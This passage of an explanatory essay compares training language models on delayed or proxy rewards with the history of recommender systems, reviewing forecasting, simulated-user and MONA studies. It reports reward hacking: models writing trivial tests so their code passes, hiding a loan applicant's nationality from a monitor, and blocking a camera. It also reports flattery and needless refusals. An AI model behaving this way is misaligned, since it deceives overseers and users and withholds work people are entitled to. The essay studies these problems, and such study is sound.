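Turtel and colleagues found this problem in practice. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

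The best version in the 2025 study, which combined seven forecasts per question, had an average squared error of 0.190. That was lower than the 0.215 of the model before training and the 0.202 of OpenAI's larger o1, but well above the 0.151 of Polymarket's prices.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) automatically generated questions from news, with outcomes days to several weeks away. Training reduced a 32-billion-parameter model's error on separate questions written by people from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model was barely better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

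Ye and colleagues got more training from each outcome by asking about the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Their model also searched for its own evidence, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% on one set of later events. However, forecasts of the same event are all scored against one outcome, which depends partly on chance, so four of them are less informative than forecasts of four separate events.

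### Leaked answers

When a developer trains a model on past events, the outcomes may already be available to it. If so, the model can earn the reward without learning to forecast.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that a model may recall an outcome from the text it learned from, and that telling it to ignore later events does not reliably work. The paper is about testing forecasters, but the same problem affects training. Using only events that happened after the model's release avoids it.

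Search results can also leak answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic. Search engines can use later information to rank older pages, so checking the pages' dates is not enough. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, therefore used several filters when they trained a model to search the web for evidence. In a note added in October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* reports a smaller leak, in which eight of 1,024 news summaries contained the market's price or a number close to it.

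A training question may itself reveal the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write questions from news articles. Over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on questions without removing these leaks made the model's forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for clues that were absent from the test.

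The choice of questions can leak information too. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows in 2025 that the question has already been resolved can deduce that the answer is no.

Training can itself teach a model about later events. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the earlier primary. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues showed each question once, in date order, because a second pass let the model learn about later events. Paleka and colleagues object that in date order a model practices only shorter forecasts, since it has just learned about the preceding events. But Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so this leak may matter less than the others.

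The surest protection is to use questions that nobody can answer yet. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training on questions that resolved only after training had ended. Since the outcomes were not available as rewards, the researchers used rubrics, or written criteria, instead. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system that uses real outcomes as rewards but has to wait for them.

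Forecasting also differs from giving advice. A model's forecast of an election does not change the result, which makes the outcome hard to manipulate. But records of past events only show what happened after the choices people made, not what would have happened if someone had followed the model's advice. A good forecaster may therefore need other training to become a good adviser.

### Simulating the rest of a conversation

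A chatbot's answer can affect how the rest of a conversation goes. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to measure this effect by having another language model play the user. After each possible answer, the simulated user continued the conversation for a few more turns. The reward was the expected score of the whole conversation:

task success − cost of length + rating of interactivity

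Rewarding a response for its effect on later turns can favour a clarifying question that makes the present answer less complete but the final result better. Rewarding only the immediate answer would often favour a guess. In a comparison of windows of one, two and three future turns, longer windows generally worked better.

In simulated tests, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on difficult maths problems from 11% to 16.5%. Instructing the original model to ask more questions raised accuracy to only 12.5%. Interactivity ratings rose more, which is less surprising because the reward included such a rating. The better evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with a chatbot. Those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

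These results support looking a few turns ahead, but they provide little evidence about outcomes that take weeks. RLHS, the method that trained shop assistants with hindsight, looks further ahead by simulating what a customer learns after a purchase. With either approach, errors in the simulated user can accumulate more in a longer simulation. Running more simulated conversations would average out random variation, but it would not correct for a simulated user who is more patient than real people.

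### The case against distant rewards

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) examine cases where a model can earn a later reward by changing the conditions under which it receives that reward. They call proxy exploitation "reward hacking". An exploit may take one step, such as flattering a user, or several, such as disabling a camera and then doing something the camera would have revealed.

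The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA keeps the present reward r but replaces the later rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

ordinary training: maximize r + expected later rewards

MONA: maximize r + approval

The overseer can think far ahead but must judge the action without seeing its consequences. The approval could come from a person, a lengthy research project, or a model trained on people's judgements.

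In one experiment at Google DeepMind, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got one reward for correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and another when its program passed them. If the task is to identify prime numbers, tests on 4, 6, 8 and 9 are correct, but a program that always answers "not prime" passes them. Ordinary training led the model to write tests like these. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs.

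Suppose, for example, that a model earns 1 point for writing tests, whether thorough or trivial, and that the program it writes next earns 0.6 points with thorough tests and 1 point with trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, by 2 points to 1.6. Under MONA, the later points don't count towards the choice of tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests more approval, the model learns to write them. If the overseer can't tell the difference, both kinds get the same reward, and the model has no incentive to prefer trivial tests.

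Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other settings. In a simulated loan task, ordinary training taught a model to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes so that a monitor would miss it. In a simple grid world, an agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both. All three settings were small and designed to make these exploits possible, so the results do not show how often exploits would arise in ordinary products.

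A model trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take one step. It would still reward flattery if the overseer liked it, and a model still has an incentive to make its action look better than it is. In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify the loss in performance.

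### Delay, noise and influence

All four approaches avoid waiting for a new outcome during training, but they depend on different substitutes:

| Approach | How it avoids the delay | Main sources of error | What the model can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMB Bench | Simulates the remaining days | Chance in each quarter; wrong rules in the simulator | The simulated business |
| Resolved forecasts | Uses past events | Chance in each event; leaked answers | Its forecast, but not the event |
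| CollabLLM | Simulates a few more turns | Simulated users who behave unlike real ones | The simulated user's replies |
| MONA | Asks an overseer to predict | Mistaken predictions by the overseer | The overseer's opinion of each step |

More data reduces the error from chance, but not the other errors in the table. Training on resolved forecasts gives a model the least opportunity to manipulate the outcome, but it teaches the model the least about how to act.

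Scoring one morning at a time lowered the wholesaler's profit in the onion experiment, but scoring one step at a time improved the programs in MONA. The difference is that the onion score omitted later costs, which MONA's overseer is supposed to consider. An experienced buyer judging each morning's orders might have objected to filling the warehouse with onions. Training on the final result makes more sense when that result is harder to exploit than the judge is to mislead, as quarterly profit was in SMB Bench.

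A user's satisfaction after three months is easier to exploit than audited profit. A chatbot could raise satisfaction by giving better advice or by gradually changing what the user wants, as the simulated recommenders did when they polarized their users. MONA would remove the incentive to prepare such a change over several conversations. But its overseer would have to judge advice without seeing the results, and could approve bad advice that a user would also have rated highly on the first day.

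## What the recommender record predicts for language models, and where the comparison fails

Recommender systems learned from user reactions for more than a decade before chatbots did. If the comparison between them is sound, it should yield testable predictions about language models. Five follow, with the evidence for and against each.

### Proxies chosen because they predict retention

When a company trains a model to raise a signal that predicts retention, the signal should become a worse predictor. The model learns ways to raise it that were rare in the data behind the correlation, like the reminders in the earlier example.

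Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, are a good test case. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. Meta trained it with RLHF, using annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. On users' prompts, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a seven-day A/B test, people used the characters about as regularly as before, and those who used them did so 2.9% less. Meta now tries to keep this win rate below 65%.

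The other seven public versions increased both measures of use, so the proxy worked under moderate optimization and failed under stronger optimization. The outcome was also engagement over one week, so this result supports the mechanism more than the exact prediction about retention.

Meta's experiment with hearts fits too. Hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, but helpfulness fell as Han and colleagues put more weight on hearts. Chai's results are mixed. All three of its reward models raised retention, but the one that lengthened conversations most raised it least. Evidently, a signal can lose some of its value when it is optimized and still be useful.

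### Tests shorter than the delay

If A/B tests end before long-term effects appear, developers will probably approve some harmful changes. A version of Facebook's feed with fewer quality terms would have passed a one-month test, but its users were less active after two years. At Netflix, however, none of the changes that looked good after 14 days was significantly harmful after 63 days, and most platform experts consider such reversals rare. The prediction is therefore more plausible for changes that sacrifice quality for immediate appeal than for product changes in general.

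Training a chatbot on user reactions can easily be such a change, and Meta tests its AI characters for only seven days. Experts estimate that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If a chatbot's slow effects follow an exponential curve with the same half-life, a seven-day test captures on average

1 − (1 − 2^(−7/30))/(7 ln 2/30) ≈ 8%

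of the eventual effect. A change that immediately raises use by 1% but gradually costs 5% would show a gain of 0.6% in the test and end in a loss of 4%. The half-life is a guess, since people may tire of a chatbot faster or more slowly than of a feed.

The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence for this prediction than it may seem, because nobody needed a longer test to see the flattery.

### Ratings given before the outcome

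The recommender record predicts that people who rate an answer before they know its result will reward answers that please them. This prediction has better evidence than the others. Shoppers rated a misleading chatbot about as highly as a more honest one until they learned what they had bought. Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could mislead or disempower them.

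Something similar happens within a single conversation. Nie and colleagues observed that users often didn't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that came later. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions, even where a question would have led to a better answer.

Later ratings also have problems. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* describes the ratings people give after consuming an item as part of a feedback loop that can have unintended consequences. For example, if a chatbot tells someone that a television is excellent, they may rate it higher even after watching it for a month.

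### Replacing one fast proxy with another

Replacing one fast proxy with another will probably shift the exploitation to a different behavior rather than end it. For example, rewarding predicted thumbs-up at Meta discouraged clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward for edits led its coding agent to ask too many. Rewarding hearts encouraged goodbyes that Chai's signal would have discouraged, and YouTube's use of watch time penalized misleading thumbnails but rewarded padding.

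However, a new proxy can still be an improvement. Few viewers would want YouTube to return to its 2011 ranking. The prediction cannot be proven wrong if any new flaw counts as confirmation. A fairer version would say that the new exploits do about as much harm as the old ones, but there is little evidence for that. Facebook's survey-based ranking of Reels may be a counterexample, since satisfaction, engagement and retention all rose, though creators may not have had time to adapt.

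Some unwanted behaviors don't come from the proxy. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the language model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, which a different reward model would not have fixed.

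### Outcomes that depend on the user

A system can raise return visits or later satisfaction by changing the user, but it cannot raise an audited profit through persuasion alone. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyses in theory how recommendations influence what users believe and prefer, which affects the feedback the system learns from. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, predicts in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) that AI systems that get better at long-term planning will influence users whenever this helps to meet an engagement target. He concedes that it is hard to tell how much recommenders change people's preferences now.

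Most of the evidence that language models do this comes from simulated users. Kongsilp's small shopping models did much better when trained on true outcomes than when trained on users' reactions, but this was because the users reacted politely even when the models failed, not because the models had changed what the users wanted.

External outcomes can also be poor targets. Suppose a model manages people's savings and gets a reward for each quarter's return. A safe strategy earns 2% every quarter. A risky one earns 4% in 19 quarters out of 20 and loses 60% in the other, so it averages 0.8%. In any one quarter, the risky strategy has a 95% chance of looking better. Training on a million accounts does not help if they all lose money in the same crash. The model never has to persuade a client, so the prediction about manipulation holds, but rewarding an external outcome does not rule out other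 exploits.

### Was delay the cause?

Recommender systems shared several conditions besides delayed outcomes. Most large platforms earn money from advertising, so they profit from attention whether or not it benefits users. People disagree about what is valuable, and creators adapt to whatever a ranking rewards. Another explanation, from Lerman, is that behaviour is a systematically biased guide to what people want and need. If so, more data or better predictions would not help.

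We can separate these explanations by looking for cases where a proxy failed even though a supposed cause was absent. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, which the site ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with a few early downloads appeared higher and so gained more, and popularity was only weakly related to quality as measured in a control group. Nearly all of the supposed causes were absent: nobody sold advertising, the songs stayed the same, and listeners could tell immediately whether they liked one.

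| Where a proxy failed | Late outcome | Funded by advertising | Creators adapted | Dispute about value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube clickbait | no | yes | yes | little |
| Extra ads in Google search | yes | yes | little | little |
| Netflix's proxy reward | yes | mostly no | little | little |
| GPT-4o's flattery | no | no | no | some |
| Onion orders at the simulated wholesaler | partly | no | no | no |
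| MusicLab | no | no | no | little |

None of the four conditions is necessary for a proxy to fail, since each is absent or minor in several of these cases. They may still make failures more likely or harder to correct.

Google's ads are the best evidence that delay matters. Once the company could predict how people would gradually learn to ignore ads, it halved the number it showed on mobile devices. It depended on advertising throughout, so its motive stayed the same. This case also counts against Lerman's explanation, because people's clicks were a good measure of their annoyance when Google observed them for long enough.

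But Google lost money when people ignored its ads. At Facebook, staff warned within months that the ranking favoured divisive posts, and Zuckerberg later declined to extend a fix if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI). Earlier evidence would probably not have changed that decision, because the company's priorities explain it better than the delay in evidence does.

Netflix, a subscription service for which advertising matters less, also found that models that scored higher on its proxy reward did not necessarily leave members more satisfied. It had earlier moved from star ratings towards clicks and watch time because, according to Stray, few people use explicit controls. A shortage of ratings thus led Netflix to the same kind of signal that advertising-funded platforms chose, which suggests that advertising may do more to explain why a company keeps a bad proxy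 than why it adopts one.

Disagreement about value matters most in politics. In Stray and colleagues' ranking experiment, polarization fell but users reported slightly worse experiences, and waiting longer would not settle which result a platform should prefer. The supply response is harder to isolate because creators had usually adapted before anyone measured the effects. Their adaptation can make a tolerable proxy harmful, as in the model of quality and bait, but chatbots developed similar faults without any outside creators.

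Delay explains why companies were slow to notice some failures better than it explains why their proxies were faulty. It probably mattered a great deal for Google's ads, YouTube's tabloid videos and people's dependence on chatbots, but it mattered little for clickbait or flattery.

### Wei's claim about verification

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule that seems to favour fast feedback. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he argues that the easier it is to check solutions to a problem, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five conditions:

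- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check correlates closely with quality;
- it can rank solutions by how good they are.

Hearts on a chatbot's messages arrive quickly and in large numbers, but they correlate only loosely with quality. Wei's rule therefore implies only that a model trained on hearts will get good at earning them, not that it will be a good chatbot.

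His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks that are easy to verify. But he also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few slow benchmarks to compare with the fast ones. The evidence therefore cannot show how much harder slow tasks are.

Wei's example of a slow task is testing a diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but verifying the benefits would take years. He points out that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a maths problem. For a diet, researchers could run a long trial to learn which early measurements, such as cholesterol after a month, predict later health. These surrogates would be less reliable than an answer key. The answer to a maths problem stays correct however heavily a model is trained to match it, but a model that designs diets to lower cholesterol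 may find harmful ones unlike any in the trial.

Slow outcomes also tend to be noisy, which is a separate obstacle. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, so even a clean check provides at most one bit per 12,000 tokens. Now suppose good advice raises a person's chance of success after three months from 50% to 55%. If half of users get good advice and half get ordinary advice, one user's result provides

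H(0.525) − ½[H(0.5) + H(0.55)] ≈ 0.0018 bits

about which kind they got, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A developer would need results from about 550 users to get as much information as one clean pass-or-fail check can provide. This would be just as true if the results arrived immediately.

### Writing content instead of selecting it

A recommender can only show people what someone has already made. If no video praises a particular user's business plan, the recommender has none to show, but a chatbot can write that praise in seconds. Training also adapts a language model's output to the metric, as creators on a platform adapt what they make. YouTube's creators took months to respond to watch time, while each round of Meta's training on hearts took one or two days.

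The two kinds of system can also be combined. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a method that uses engagement with real posts to train a language model to write social media posts. With such a model, a supply response would not require human creators to learn anything.

On the other hand, a developer can withdraw a faulty model. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. Facebook could change its formula just as quickly, but political parties that had learned to attack their opponents would not necessarily stop.

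### Raters, simulations and limits on drift

Developers can also pay trained people to judge answers. Nie and colleagues used annotators' choices as the main reward because they found predicted user reactions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. They used those predictions only to help select replies for other training data. Learning from annotators has an advantage over learning from users' clicks, but the advantage depends on what the annotators judge. Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, and version 12 failed even with their choices as the main reward.

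Annotators' choices can go out of date, too. Meta's September 2024 reward model correctly predicted 61% of choices in that month's batch of interactive chats. On the next two batches, from October and November, it was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

Simulated outcomes help where someone can write down the rules, as researchers did for shop assistants and the produce wholesaler. It is much harder to simulate how a person changes over months of watching videos or talking to a chatbot companion, so language models have this advantage only on certain tasks.

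Another safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL measures how much their probabilities for answers differ. The best possible model under this rule gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the answer's reward. If a feature adds Δ to the reward, training multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(Δ/β). In Meta's experiment with hearts, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, which is about four times the odds. If this formula described that training, doubling β would have reduced the factor from four to two and the share to 1.4%. It would also have reduced useful changes, since the penalty treats good and bad changes alike.

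The penalty may also limit drift less than it seems to. Nie and colleagues compare the model with a moving average of its initial and intermediate versions. This reference follows the model, so it penalizes gradual drift less than a fixed starting point would. The safeguard also exists in recommender systems, where Kuaishou used a reference model to limit how far survey answers could shift its ranking scores.

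### Views on the comparison

*What are you optimizing for?* (Jonathan Stray and co-authors, 2021) applies ideas from AI research to recommenders by treating their design as a value alignment problem, meaning the problem of getting an AI system to act according to the values of the people it serves. It proposes, among other things, involving those people in the system's design and operation and asking them for informed, deliberative judgements. Deliberation would help with impulsive clicks and perhaps with flattery. The judgements also have to be informed, because deliberation alone would not have helped the shoppers, who lacked the facts.

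Stray (2023) applies lessons from recommender systems to software that chooses reports for intelligence analysts. If analysts click on reports about one threat, the software may show them more, and agencies may then collect more information about that threat and neglect others. This would be a kind of supply response without advertisers or commercial creators. Stray recommends that people regularly rate the quality of the software's selections, and he thinks any formal metric can probably be gamed. He argues from what happened in recommenders and simulations, so he shows a risk but not how large it is.

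Han and colleagues find the same history encouraging. They cite YouTube's 2016 system as a precedent for their work with hearts and consider behavioural signals a viable alternative to hand-labelled data. YouTube's success shows that noisy signals can train a system on a huge scale, but it is weaker evidence that users benefit.

Other work gives reasons to doubt that language models must repeat the bad outcomes of recommenders. In the simulations in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), recommenders that maximized engagement generally led to worse outcomes than ones with better-aligned goals, but not always. The subtitle of Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media’s Original Sin* (2025) is "You are what you say you are—not just what you click", and people do tell chatbots what they want, which is information that feeds seldom receive. However, someone can ask for honest criticism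 and then give a thumbs-up to praise, and training on the thumbs-up would teach the model to ignore the request.

Nie and colleagues offer a more practical reason for optimism. They describe repeated releases as self-correcting, because Meta fixed most faults within a few versions. In one set of tests, needless refusals exceeded 30% in two early versions before settling at around 20%, and emoji use fell after a spike around version 12. But Meta knew when refusals and emojis had become a problem because it was counting them. If a lonely user gradually came to depend on one of the characters, Meta's engagement measures would improve.
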